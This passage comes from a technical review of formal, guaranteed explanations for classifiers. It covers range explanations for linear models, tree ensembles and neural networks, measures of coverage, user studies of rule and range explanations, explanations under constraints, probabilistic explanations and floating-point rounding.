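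For the Iris flower, Twostep narrows the sepal width range to 2.84–4.40, which allows a petal length of up to 1.73 and a petal width of up to 0.38. The new explanation covers 13 flowers in the dataset instead of 8.

The order of the features still matters. Suppose the linear classifier outputs +1 only if the score is above 0.5 and otherwise abstains or outputs −1. The explanation of f₁ = 0.0526, f₂ = 0.3 must then include both features. The table shows the result of each method for both orders, with p = 0.5 and ε ignored.

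| Method | Widened first | Range of f₁ | Range of f₂ | Share of the box covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onestep | f₁ | Below 0.188 | 0.3 or more | 13.1% |
| Onestep | f₂ | Up to 0.053 | Above 0.246 | 4.0% |
| Twostep | f₁ | Below 0.154 | 0.287 or more | 11.0% |
| Twostep | f₂ | Up to 0.086 | Above 0.260 | 6.4% |

Twostep reduces the difference between the two orders, but it does not always increase coverage. If the order is good, sharing the room reduces coverage.

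Rocha Filho and colleagues list two further limitations in the 2026 paper. Coverage falls as the number of features grows, and starting from one minimal explanation can miss a shorter one that might cover more. The linear example shows that it can also miss a longer one that covers more.

They suggest that future methods could treat the choice of ranges as a single optimisation problem. For a linear classifier, this problem is easy. Let hⱼ be the distance from the instance's value to the harmless end of feature j's range, and dⱼ the distance by which the new range extends in the harmful direction. The ranges with the greatest coverage maximise

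log(h₁ + d₁) + … + log(hₙ + dₙ), subject to |w₁|d₁ + … + |wₙ|dₙ ≤ the instance's score minus the threshold

with each dⱼ between zero and the distance to the end of the feature's range. The objective is concave and the constraints are linear, so standard solvers can find the best answer quickly. In the original example, with the threshold at zero, the solution spends all the spare score on f₁ and gives the explanation that covers 56.9 per cent.

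### Natural end points in tree ensembles

In a tree ensemble, all values of a feature between two neighbouring thresholds have the same effect. A program can therefore treat the intervals as categories and add them to the explanation one by one. The result is exactly maximal, and the method needs no step size or tolerance.

In the boosted Iris model with six trees, the explanation "petal length = 1.4" widens to "petal length below 2.45". The range can't include the next interval, because Versicolor always scores higher than Setosa there. The explanation therefore covers every flower that the model classifies as Setosa.

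Izza and colleagues tested this in 2023 on majority-vote forests of 100 trees for 38 datasets. Most explanations with ranges took a few seconds or less to compute. On Spambase, the average was 0.94 seconds with ranges and 0.15 seconds with exact values. The corresponding averages were 28 and 1.3 seconds on Vowel, and 144 and 0.8 seconds on a breast cancer dataset with 33 features. The slow cases were forests with many thresholds.

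On three datasets, no feature's range widened, because these datasets contain only yes-or-no features. Allowing both values would be the same as dropping the feature from the explanation, and a minimal explanation has no feature that can be dropped.

### The most general explanation of a tree ensemble

A program can also search for the explanation with the greatest coverage, because the number of intervals is finite. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage by multiplying the shares of each feature's range that the explanation allows. An explanation that allows half of one feature's range and a fifth of another's covers 10 per cent of the box. The solver works with the logarithms of these shares, which turns the product into a sum.

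The search uses two solvers in turn, as in the hitting-set method for minimum-size explanations:

1. One solver proposes the region with the greatest coverage that contains the instance and meets all the conditions recorded so far. The first proposal is the whole box.
2. The other solver searches this region for an input that the ensemble puts in a different class.
3. If it finds one, the program records a new condition, which is that at least one feature's range must stop short of the counterexample.
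4. If it finds none, the region is the most general explanation.

The first region to pass is the largest correct one. Every correct region excludes all the counterexamples found so far, so it meets the recorded conditions. Each proposal is the largest region that meets those conditions, so no correct region can be larger than the one proposed.

The paper gives an example with a forest of three trees that classifies a flower with a petal width of 0.2 as Setosa. The same flower with a petal width of 0.8 is a counterexample, because the forest would classify it as Versicolor. The nearest threshold is 0.75, so the next proposal must keep the petal width below that. This range is sufficient, because two of the three trees vote for Setosa whenever the petal width is below 0.75. If petal width runs from 0 to 3, the explanation covers a quarter of the feature space.

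In the worst case, the number of proposals grows exponentially with both the number of features and the number of intervals. The table shows average results for majority-vote forests on six of the twelve datasets in the experiments, with 25 predictions per dataset. "Ordinary" means ranges that are maximal but not necessarily the widest.

| Dataset (features) | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, most general | Regions proposed | Seconds, ordinary | Seconds, most general |
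|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (4) | 9.7% | 9.9% | 8.1 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Lupus (3) | 19.9% | 26.6% | 6.4 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Banknote (4) | 11.8% | 24.1% | 8.3 | 0.12 | 21.0 |
| Bupa (6) | 0.4% | 4.2% | 18.6 | 0.15 | 13.0 |
| Appendicitis (7) | 5.3% | 18.4% | 62.7 | 0.16 | 97.2 |
| Wine (13) | 1.5% | 3.5% | 140.7 | 0.27 | 196.1 |

The gain was small on Iris but large on most of the other datasets in the table. For one Ecoli prediction, the most general explanation covered 6,350 times as much as the ordinary one, presumably because the ordinary one limited some feature to a very narrow range.

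Explanations with greater coverage sometimes listed more features. On Lupus, the average number rose from 1.4 to 1.8. The search starts from the whole box instead of a minimal explanation, so it can add a feature if that allows the others to vary more.

When used for the proposals, a commercial integer-programming solver finished every test within the 15-minute limit, but a MaxSAT solver with the same formulation ran out of time on 20 of the 25 Wine predictions.

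All six datasets have at most 13 features, and the counterexample search is at least as hard as the entailment queries for exact values. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva write in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* that SAT and MaxSAT methods often fail to scale as trees become deeper and more numerous, so they use ensembles of rules, which have a simpler structure. A most general explanation requires many counterexample searches, so as tree ensembles grow, it will become impractical to compute sooner than a single minimal explanation.

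### Ranges for neural networks

Onestep and Twostep also work for ReLU networks if each optimisation includes the network's MILP constraints. Rocha Filho and colleagues tried this in 2026 on networks with one hidden layer, which had as many units as there were input features (4 to 34).

A MILP solver that runs out of time can still give a correct range. While it searches for the smallest value of fᵢ with a counterexample, it keeps a proven lower bound on that value. The program can end the range just below this bound. The range may be narrower than necessary, but it contains no counterexample.

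Ranges limit each feature separately, so they fit badly when a network's answer depends on how features relate to each other. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) define a space explanation as any condition on the features that guarantees the class, such as "f₂ is at most f₁ + f₃". Range explanations are a special case.

The method relies on a theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1957. Let A be the statement that the features have the instance's values. Let B consist of the network's constraints, the input box and the statement that another class wins. A and B contradict each other, since the network gives the instance its own class. Craig's theorem then guarantees an "interpolant", a condition with three properties:

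- It follows from A, so the instance satisfies it.
- It contradicts B, so no input that satisfies it gets another class.
- It mentions only variables that occur in both A and B, which here are the features.

An interpolant is therefore a space explanation that includes the instance. The solver extracts it from the proof that A and B contradict each other, and different proofs and extraction rules give different results. In the linear example, one proof can give two different interpolants. "−0.8 f₁ + 2 f₂ is at least 0.558" covers the inputs that score at least as high as the instance, and "−0.8 f₁ + 2 f₂ + 0.05 is positive" covers every input with the answer +1. Another proof uses the fact that f₂ cannot be negative and gives the range "f₁ below 0.0625".

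Labbaf and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation on a neural network that has one hidden layer of 50 units and predicts heart attacks from 13 features. They computed the ranges with a network verifier and limited the number of attempts to widen each one. The table shows averages per patient.

| Explanation | Solver calls | Seconds | Features no longer fixed to one value | Conditions in the explanation |
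|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 13 | 0.08 | 38% | 8.1 |
| Ranges | 40.4 | 0.53 | 79% | 9.3 |
| Space explanation | 1 | 0.04 | 100% | 51.0 |

The space explanations were the fastest to compute but by far the longest. The region covered by a space explanation overlapped with that of the range explanation, but each included inputs that the other left out. Starting the interpolation from a range explanation instead of the instance gave a region strictly larger than the ranges and took 2.5 seconds per patient.

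An explanation with 51 inequalities over 13 features is hard to understand. Removing every unnecessary inequality cut explanations of this length to an average of 3.8 inequalities, but took 17 seconds. On a network with three hidden layers that predicts obesity levels, this complete reduction exceeded the two-hour limit for the dataset. For MNIST digits, the explanations had at least 209 conditions, and more than 67,000 in one version. For most versions, even a simpler reduction ran out of time.

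Another option is to vary only two features and keep the rest at the instance's values, which gives a shape in the plane that a program can draw. For some patients, this shape followed the true boundary closely and showed, for example, how the predicted risk depended on age and blood pressure together. The explanation may not hold for patients who differ in the other 11 features.

The number of solver calls also affects how the methods scale. Labbaf and colleagues resized MNIST images to between 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 pixels and explained them with their own program and with VeriX. VeriX's running time rose steeply with image size because it makes one call per pixel. A space explanation takes one call at any image size, so its running time stayed fairly stable. That call is also easy, since all the inputs have fixed values and the solver only has to propagate them through the network.

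VeriX became the faster method as layers were added. On networks with one to four hidden layers of 50 units each, its running time grew moderately, while that of the space explanations grew much faster. Labbaf and colleagues think this is because their solver has no optimisations for neural networks. A 2026 response to this problem was to fix the units' activations, which made explanations of deeper networks possible.

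### What would still work for curved kernels?

Onestep cannot handle polynomial or Gaussian kernels as it stands, because the constraint that the prediction changes is nonlinear. Stepwise widening and binary search can, because they only need a check that is right whenever it confirms a range. As with exact values, the explanation is still sufficient if the check is incomplete, meaning that it fails to confirm some valid ranges, but the ranges it gives may be narrower than the true ones. A better bound gradually moves their limits outwards.

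The Gaussian machine with support vectors at (0, 0) and (1, 0) shows how much a loose bound can cost. It answers +1 whenever f₁ is below 0.5, so the widest correct range for the instance f₁ = 0.2 is "f₁ below 0.5". If the program bounds the two terms of the score separately over the full range of f₂, it cannot confirm any range of f₁. Cutting the range of f₂ into pieces helps:

| Pieces of f₂ | Range of f₁ that the check confirms |
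|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 3 (cut at 0.5 and 0.75) | Below 0.281 |
| 10 (equal steps in f₂²) | Below 0.45 |
| 100 (equal steps in f₂²) | Below 0.495 |

A user who sees "f₁ below 0.281" cannot tell whether the limit comes from the machine or from the check. The program can test this by searching for a counterexample just above the limit. If it finds one, the limit comes from the machine. Here it would find none until f₁ reached 0.5, so it should report the limit as provisional.

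## What does a user learn from ranges that exact values do not show?

Ranges let an explanation apply to more people. Rocha Filho and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation that lists a height of 180 cm and an age of 56. If the same explanation holds for any height from 175 to 185 cm and any age from 50 to 60, it covers 121 combinations of whole centimetres and years instead of one.

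A range also shows how far a value can change without changing the prediction. In another of their examples, a model predicts diabetes for a patient with a glucose reading of 194 and a body mass index (BMI) of 35.9. With ranges, the explanation is a glucose reading of 188.96 to 199 and a BMI of 35.66 to 67.10. The prediction would therefore stay the same if the glucose reading were off by five points. An explanation with exact values would list only 194 and 35.9, whether or not the prediction allowed for such an error.

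### How many other cases does an explanation cover?

In a 2026 experiment, Rocha Filho and colleagues used 12 datasets with 4 to 34 features, all rescaled to between 0 and 1. For each dataset, they trained a linear support vector machine and a neural network with one hidden layer on a quarter of the cases, then explained the predictions for the rest. The linear models were right on 87 per cent of cases on average and the networks on 83 per cent.

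They compared Onestep with Twostep, which shares the room for widening among the features. The table shows the average number of cases in the dataset that an explanation covers, including the explained case. The Twostep figures are for a first pass that widens each range 25 per cent of the way.

| Dataset (features) | Cases | Linear, Onestep | Linear, Twostep | Network, Onestep | Network, Twostep |
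|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (4) | 150 | 30.41 | 35.04 | 19.57 | 21.81 |
| Blood Transfusion (4) | 748 | 519.92 | 520.85 | 149.55 | 157.78 |
| Banknote (4) | 1,372 | 36.03 | 49.60 | 25.15 | 33.34 |
| User Knowledge (5) | 403 | 38.29 | 37.81 | 12.85 | 13.91 |
| Vertebral Column (6) | 310 | 27.51 | 27.89 | 12.94 | 14.34 |
| Pima (8) | 768 | 12.07 | 15.52 | 7.42 | 8.90 |
| Glass (9) | 214 | 24.66 | 26.19 | 1.46 | 2.52 |
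| Wine (13) | 178 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Climate (18) | 540 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Parkinsons (22) | 195 | 2.20 | 2.21 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Breast Cancer (30) | 569 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Ionosphere (34) | 351 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The paper's headline result is that Twostep increases coverage by up to 72.60 per cent. That figure is for the neural network on the Glass dataset, where the average explanation covered 2.52 of the 214 cases, up from 1.46. If we exclude the case being explained, the average rose from about half a case to one and a half. The median gain over the 24 comparisons in the table is about 2 per cent.

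The effect of using Twostep instead of Onestep varied widely between individual predictions. For the linear model on User Knowledge, Twostep's explanation covered more cases than Onestep's for 60 predictions, fewer for 89 and the same number for 154. On Banknote, the change in coverage ranged from a loss of 66 per cent to a 51-fold increase.

Both methods explained the linear models in 0.15 seconds or less on average. For the networks, Onestep averaged 0.14 to 1.9 seconds and Twostep 0.16 to almost 5 seconds, with Ionosphere the slowest.

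Both methods return ranges, so the experiment does not compare ranges with exact values. With continuous measurements, an explanation that used exact values would usually cover only the case it explains. If so, ranges added almost no coverage for Climate, Breast Cancer and Ionosphere, where an explanation covered fewer than 0.1 other cases on average.

### Why does coverage shrink as explanations get longer?

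Each feature in an explanation adds a condition that a case has to meet, and Ribeiro and colleagues note for Anchors that adding conditions to a rule can only reduce its coverage. If each range admits half of all cases, independently of the others, an explanation with three features covers an eighth of them and one with ten features covers about a thousandth. In a dataset of a few hundred cases, the ten-feature explanation would cover only the case it explains.

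Half is a plausible figure for a typical case when Onestep explains a linear model. Onestep leaves most features almost no room to move in the harmful direction, so the explanation covers a second person only if nearly all of that person's values on the listed features favour the prediction about as strongly or more strongly. Twostep divides the spare score more evenly but can't increase the total.

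An extra condition can still raise coverage if it lets another range widen, as the limit on f₂ did in the two-feature example.

### Is coverage a good measure of usefulness?

Explanations can have high coverage because the model gives most cases the same prediction. The Blood Transfusion dataset records whether 748 blood donors gave again, and about three quarters of them did not. The linear model's explanations covered about 520 of these cases, or 70 per cent. A correct explanation covers only cases with the same prediction, so the model must have given at least that many donors the same answer. An explanation that applies to most donors may therefore show little more than that the model nearly always predicts "no".

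The type of model and the number of classes also matter. On the same blood donors, the network's explanations covered only about 150 cases. On Glass, the linear model's explanations covered about 25 cases and the network's covered fewer than three. However, Rocha Filho and colleagues had reduced the linear model's task to two classes, while the network had to distinguish six.

Low coverage does not prove that a case has no slack, because a range can widen without reaching another case in the dataset. To test for such slack, Rocha Filho and colleagues made 100 artificial copies of each case and shifted every feature at random, by up to 0.1 on most datasets. For Breast Cancer and Ionosphere, they limited the shifts to 0.001, since larger ones could have taken every copy outside the ranges of both methods. On Breast Cancer, Twostep covered more copies than Onestep for 136 of the network's predictions,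 although it had covered more real cases for only two. Twostep did find extra slack for these predictions, but far too little to help a user reason about other patients.

The average width of the ranges does not reliably indicate coverage. For the linear model on Iris, Twostep reduced the reported width by 1.2 per cent but increased coverage by 15 per cent. The reported widths are also probably totals, although the paper defines them as averages per listed feature. Such averages could not exceed 1 on this scale, but the reported figures run from about 2 to 18.

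### What does the end of a range mean?

A person's prediction does not necessarily change when a value falls outside its range. In the grading example by Izza and colleagues, the explanation of one student's B gives ranges of 0 to 6.6 for the quiz and 7 to 8.8 for the project. These ranges do not show that a quiz mark of 7 would have earned this student an A.

In fact, the student would have needed about 8.34. The range stops at 6.6 because the explanation also has to hold for students with full marks in the exam and the homework. The lower limit for the project is even more misleading, because this student would still have earned a B with no project at all. By contrast, the upper limit for the project is close to a real turning point, because a mark of 9 would have earned an A. A user cannot tell from the ranges alone which limits are turning points for this student.

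A different set of ranges may be equally valid. For the diabetes patient, Twostep gives ranges of 190.56 to 199 for glucose and 34.45 to 67.10 for BMI. Onestep's lower limit for BMI is 35.66, so someone who had seen only that explanation might think that a BMI of 35 would change the prediction. It would not, because a BMI of 35 and the patient's glucose reading of 194 both fall within Twostep's ranges.

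The ranges in an explanation also guarantee the prediction only as a set. A reader cannot assume that the lower glucose limit from Onestep (188.96) and the lower BMI limit from Twostep (34.45) together guarantee it, because each BMI limit depends on the lower glucose limit in the same explanation.

A narrow range does not prove that the model is sensitive to a feature. For one wine, Onestep gives flavanoids a range of 0.34 to 0.34, as if the classification depended on the second decimal place. The range is this narrow because Onestep widened the range for total phenols first. Twostep allows flavanoids to rise to 0.48 but lowers the upper limit for total phenols from 1.95 to 1.57.

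A person who wants a different outcome needs a contrastive explanation, which identifies features that could alter the prediction if their values changed. Izza and colleagues describe sufficient explanations as answers to "why?" and contrastive ones as answers to "why not some other prediction?". The student could get an A by changing only the quiz mark or only the project mark. With values added, the advice would be to score at least 8.34 on the quiz or 9 on the project.

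A range explanation can still help such a person by ruling out changes that would not work. Suppose a bank's explanation of a refusal lists an income of 20,000 to 30,000 dollars and debts above 15,000. An applicant who earns 22,000 knows that a rise to 29,000 will not help while the debts stay above 15,000. The explanation doesn't guarantee that 31,000 would be enough.

### How well do people understand rules?

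No published user study appears to compare range explanations with exact-value sufficient explanations of the same predictions. The closest evidence comes from studies of rules without a guarantee and studies of ranges in a different kind of explanation.

The 2018 user study of Anchors tested whether 26 students with some training in machine learning could predict a model's behaviour. On two tabular datasets, the students answered questions about ten new cases before seeing any explanation, after seeing one and after seeing two. They saw Anchors on one dataset and LIME, which scores each feature's influence, on the other. Ribeiro and colleagues told them to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". In the table, "right overall" is the share of questions answered multiplied by the share of those answers that were right.

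| Explanations seen | Income: answered | Income: right when answered | Income: right overall | Reoffending: answered | Reoffending: right when answered | Reoffending: right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53% |
| One LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 43% | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% |
| Two LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 71% | 63.1% | 72.9% | 46% |
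| Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 54% | 45.4% | 95.8% | 43% |

After seeing one anchor, the students were nearly always right when they answered, but they answered far fewer questions. The rule's clear limits seem to have helped them recognise cases it did not cover, though they did not help them predict more cases correctly overall. On the income data, the students took 13 seconds per prediction after one anchor and 28.5 seconds after one LIME explanation, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors.

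Later studies gave less favourable results. *MaNtLE* (2023) introduces a program that explains models in ordinary sentences and compares it with Anchors and LIME on the income data. After people read anchors, their predictions of the model's behaviour improved in 19 per cent of cases and got worse in 31 per cent. The figures for LIME were 15 and 38 per cent. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes an earlier experiment by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, in which LIME helped people predict a model's answers on tabular data more than Anchors did.

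Hase and Bansal required participants to answer every question, and the *MaNtLE* study followed their set-up. This may explain much of the difference from the 2018 results, because a rule is little help with cases outside its coverage. A guaranteed explanation that covers only one case would have the same problem.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested six ways of displaying explanations on 438 people, most of them not experts. Each person saw seven loan decisions with one type of display. Average comprehension scores ranged from 23.0 for Anchors to 41.2 for LIME. Two of the three types of question were about how strongly, or in which direction, features influenced the decision, which an Anchors rule does not state. But people who saw LIME were also best at identifying the decision itself, so the choice of questions may not explain the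 whole gap.

### Do ranges help people more than single values?

*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence in favour of ranges. It studies two versions of counterfactual explanations, which show rejected applicants what changes to their application would get it approved. One version gave a single value for each feature, such as an income of $854. The other gave a range, such as $412 to $1,013, and guaranteed that the model would approve any application whose values all fell within their ranges.

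The 252 participants each saw one version, presented as a table, a sentence or a chart, for a series of loan decisions made by a random forest. They then answered 12 questions of three types:

- which change was most likely to get an application approved
- whether the model would approve a new application
- which feature of an approved application could cause a rejection if it changed slightly

People who saw ranges got 9.24 questions right on average, compared with 5.46 for people who saw single values. Ranges led to higher scores on all three types of question, and people who saw them also rated their own understanding higher, at 18.3 out of 25 compared with 13.5. The choice between table, sentence and chart made no significant difference to the number of right answers.

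Like a range explanation, these ranges guarantee that every input inside them gets the same answer, but they describe approved applications instead of the applicant's own case. Part of their advantage comes from the design of the test, because someone who sees a single value cannot check whether a slightly different application would be approved. The result therefore supports the claim that ranges give people information they can use, but not necessarily that ranges are easier to read.

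Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, found a smaller benefit. They asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices using a random forest's predictions. Participants saw either no explanation, feature importance scores, single-value counterfactuals or counterfactuals with ranges. Only the group with ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group with no explanation.

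Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three types of explanation, although they conclude that ranges are superior. When participants had to predict the model's output without seeing it, no group did significantly better than the others. People who had seen ranges were more willing to let the model estimate a price, but only when they could see all the features. Since the model was generally more accurate than the participants, people may have improved their estimates by staying closer to its predictions, without understanding it any better.

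### Are shorter explanations clearer?

Researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to understand. Rocha Filho and colleagues support this with George Miller's 1956 paper on how many items people can hold in short-term memory, but they did not test their explanations on people. A user study would have to measure understanding directly, because people are poor judges of how well they understand. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated at only 0.33 with their scores.

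Even a short rule can fail to give people the reason behind it. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) collected comments on different explanations of loan decisions. Twelve participants found rules useful and easy to understand, but 12 said rules were hard to understand because they came without reasoning. Wider ranges would make a rule apply to more people but not explain why the model gives them all the same decision.

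## Do the guarantees hold for realistic inputs and real software?

A sufficient explanation comes with a proof that covers every input in the box. The box can contain inputs that never occur in practice, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years of driving experience, and these tend to make explanations longer than necessary. The proof also applies to a mathematical description of the model, and the software that makes the predictions may differ slightly from that description, which can make an explanation false.

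### Inputs that cannot occur

When the deletion algorithm frees a feature, the solver may combine any value in that feature's range with any values of the other free features. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2023) gives an example with two yes-or-no features: whether a person is a woman and whether the person is pregnant. The classifier answers "yes" if either is true.

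The classifier outputs "no" for a man, and the ordinary explanation is "man, not pregnant". The solver keeps "not pregnant" because the classifier would output "yes" for a pregnant man. Adding the constraint that only women can be pregnant makes "man" sufficient on its own.

To use this knowledge, the program adds a set of constraints C to the entailment query:

E ∪ D ∪ C ⊨ P

Under the constraints, a sufficient set remains sufficient when features are added, so the deletion algorithm works as before. Every explanation found without the constraints contains one that is minimal under them. However, the guarantee no longer covers inputs that violate the constraints, such as a record that lists a man as pregnant because of a typing error.

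Constraints matter for linear classifiers too. With the score −0.8 f₁ + 2 f₂ + 0.05, fixing f₂ at 0.3 does not guarantee the answer +1, because f₁ = 1 gives −0.15. Suppose f₁ can never exceed f₂ by more than 0.4. Then f₁ is at most 0.7, the score is at least 0.09, and f₂ alone is sufficient. This constraint adds only one inequality to the linear program. Sorting the features by gain no longer works, though, because the worst value of f₁ now depends on f₂.

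### Too many explanations

Excluding impossible inputs can also create unnecessary explanations. If a classifier answers "yes" for every woman, then "woman" and "pregnant" are both minimal explanations of its answer for a pregnant woman. The second is redundant because every pregnant person is a woman.

An explanation can even name a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a classifier approves a drug for anyone who is not pregnant and doesn't use the patient's sex. Under the constraint, "man" is a minimal explanation of a man's approval, because it implies "not pregnant". An auditor who saw only this explanation might wrongly suspect the classifier of discrimination.

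The number of such explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the classifier reads only the last of n yes-or-no features, but a constraint makes that feature "yes" exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the others are "yes". With 21 features, all "yes", any ten of the first 20 guarantee that the last is "yes", so each of the 184,756 possible sets of ten is an explanation, in addition to the obvious one, the last feature itself. A program that ignored the constraint would find only the obvious one. The extra explanations therefore arise when a program excludes impossible inputs without also comparing the explanations that remain.

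Cooper and Amgoud compare them by their coverage of the possible inputs. They define three kinds of explanation:

- A coverage-based explanation is sufficient for all possible inputs, and no other sufficient set covers the same inputs and more.
- A minimal coverage-based explanation also has no feature that could be removed.
- A preferred coverage-based explanation is the one chosen from each group of minimal ones with identical coverage. If a record gives height in both centimetres and inches, only one of them needs to appear.

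Under these definitions, the remaining explanation is "woman" for the pregnant woman and "not pregnant" for the man who gets the drug. The last example has one explanation instead of 184,757.

The guarantees take a lot of computation to apply. For classifiers in general, checking whether a set is sufficient is coNP-complete. Checking whether a sufficient set is also coverage-based is Π₂ᵖ-complete, the same level of difficulty as finding a minimum-size explanation of a neural network. A program may need one such check per feature, plus two SAT calls per feature to make the result minimal.

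Considering only the cases in a dataset takes less computation. With m cases and n features, finding an ordinary explanation takes time proportional to mn², and finding a coverage-based one takes time proportional to m²n², whatever the model. But the guarantee holds only for those cases, and explanations can contradict each other. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a program that explains "a mouse is a mammal" by its milk and "an eagle is not a mammal" by its eggs. These explanations conflict for a platypus, which produces both milk and eggs.

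### Coverage-based explanations in software

PyXAI, a software library from the French research centre CRIL, computes coverage-based explanations for random forests. PyXAI's *Coverage Reasons* describes a small forest that approves a loan if the applicant earns more than 20,000 dollars or has a permanent job. Two of its three trees also test whether income is above 30,000. For a permanent employee who earns 33,000, three conditions are each sufficient: income above 20,000, income above 30,000 and a permanent job. The library discards the income-above-30,000 condition as narrower, because any income above 30,000 is also above 20,000.

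The result is a kind of range explanation, but it may not have the greatest coverage, because "income above 20,000" and "permanent job" both qualify and the order of the features determines which one the user gets.

The documentation also includes an explanation of one decision by a forest of 100 trees trained on Australian credit data. The explanation has 473 conditions from the trees, and the library condenses them to values or ranges for nine of the 14 features. The condensed version is much easier to read, but still long for a single credit decision. The page gives no running times.

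### Explanations that usually hold

Another way to shorten explanations is to allow exceptions. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, call a set of features S sufficient at threshold T when

Pr(class(x) = class(v) | x agrees with the instance v on S) ≥ T

They treat every input in the feature space as equally likely. With T = 1, this is the ordinary definition for features with finitely many values.

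As with Anchors' rules, adding a feature can lower this probability, sometimes drastically. Imagine a model that monitors two valves, each with ten positions, one of which is "closed". It reports danger only if exactly one valve is closed. Out of 100 combinations, 18 are dangerous. Now take the instance in which both are closed, which the model calls safe:

| Features fixed | Share of inputs with the answer "safe" |
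|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| First valve closed | 10% |
| Second valve closed | 10% |
| Both valves closed | 100% |

With T = 80 per cent, the deletion algorithm starts with both valves fixed. Freeing either one lowers the share to 10 per cent, so the algorithm keeps both and stops, even though the empty set passes with 82 per cent. The algorithm guarantees only local minimality, which means that no single feature can be removed. Removing several at once may still leave a set that passes, and ruling that out could require testing every subset.

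In practice this matters little for decision trees. Izza and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 99.8 per cent of the locally minimal explanations of trees were also subset-minimal. In their own tests on eight datasets, with T = 90 per cent, locally minimal explanations were almost as short as minimum-size ones. On Spambase, which has 57 features, locally minimal explanations averaged 2.6 features and minimum-size ones 2.4. The average time per explanation was between 0.13 and 2.1 seconds.

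The table shows how much explanations for random forests can shrink when they no longer have to hold in every case. It gives averages for six of the experiment's 17 datasets, with majority-vote forests and T = 95 per cent.

| Dataset (features) | Features kept, always holds | Features kept, T = 95% | Seconds, always holds | Seconds, T = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (12) | 5.6 | 3.2 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
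| Compas (11) | 5.6 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| German (21) | 12.3 | 3.2 | 0.36 | 5.40 |
| Ionosphere (34) | 21.5 | 2.9 | 0.06 | 6.59 |
| Soybean (35) | 15.6 | 8.9 | 2.05 | 4.07 |
| Parity (10) | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

On Ionosphere, more than 18 of the 21.5 features were needed only to rule out the last few per cent of inputs. The Parity explanations barely shrank.

Izza and colleagues also explained binarised neural networks, whose weights and hidden outputs are all +1 or −1, on pairs of MNIST digits. With T = 99 per cent, explanations shrank from 19–30 pixels to 9–13. They used a program that approximately counts the solutions of a logical formula, and the average time rose from half a second to 28–345 seconds. For the digits 0 and 8, 11 of 100 runs timed out.

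### Estimating the probability

For the forests, they estimated the probability by sampling. The program draws random inputs that match the fixed features, runs the model on each and counts how often the class stays the same. To get within ε of the true share with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. The deletion algorithm makes one estimate per feature, so it has to divide δ among them. With 60 features, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each estimate takes about 39,000 samples and a whole explanation takes about 2.3 million.

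The formula does not depend on the type of model. Sampling only requires running the model, so it would work just as well for Gaussian kernels and large neural networks, for which no solver can answer the exact query in reasonable time. But the user has to accept exceptions and a small chance that the estimate is wrong.

Computing the probability exactly is much harder. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, report that finding the smallest probabilistic explanation is NP^PP-complete for classifiers written as logical circuits, which puts it beyond the reach of current solvers. They prove that finding a locally minimal one takes polynomial time for a decision tree. For naive Bayes classifiers, which are linear, the running time of their method also grows with the size of the numbers in the model. Even a linear model therefore loses some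 of its advantage, because checking the worst case is no longer enough and the program has to count the inputs that keep the same prediction.

### Which inputs are likely?

The probability depends on which inputs the user considers likely. The linear classifier outputs +1 for 82.4 per cent of inputs if both features vary uniformly over the box, but for only 18.75 per cent if f₂ never exceeds 0.1. A uniform distribution also gives impossible inputs the same weight as possible ones, so a quarter of the inputs in the pregnancy example would be pregnant men.

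Drawing the samples from real data avoids this, but few real cases may match the fixed values, and next year's applicants may differ from last year's. An explanation that always holds has neither problem, since it covers every input in the box, however rare.

Izza, Huang and colleagues object that an explanation without guarantees can fit both an approved loan application and a refused one, and so offers no insight into the refusal. A probabilistic explanation with T = 95 per cent can also fit both, but it limits how often this happens under a stated distribution.

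Probabilistic explanations are useful because people can read them. Most users will learn more about a forest from an explanation with three features and a 5 per cent exception rate than from one with 21 features and no exceptions. But the exceptions may matter most to an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal.

### Does the program match the mathematics?

A proof of sufficiency usually treats the model's score as an exact real number, but computers round, so the class given to an input can depend on the order in which numbers are added. Take a classifier that adds up three features, subtracts 0.6 and answers +1 if the result is positive and −1 otherwise. For the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the exact score is zero. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives slightly more than 0.6, so the answer is +1, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6 and the answer is −1.

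Rounding error is easy to guard against in a linear model. With 60 features between 0 and 1 and weights no larger than 10, the rounding error of the score is below 10⁻¹¹, so a program can require the lowest score to exceed 10⁻¹¹ instead of zero.

The error is harder to bound for other models:

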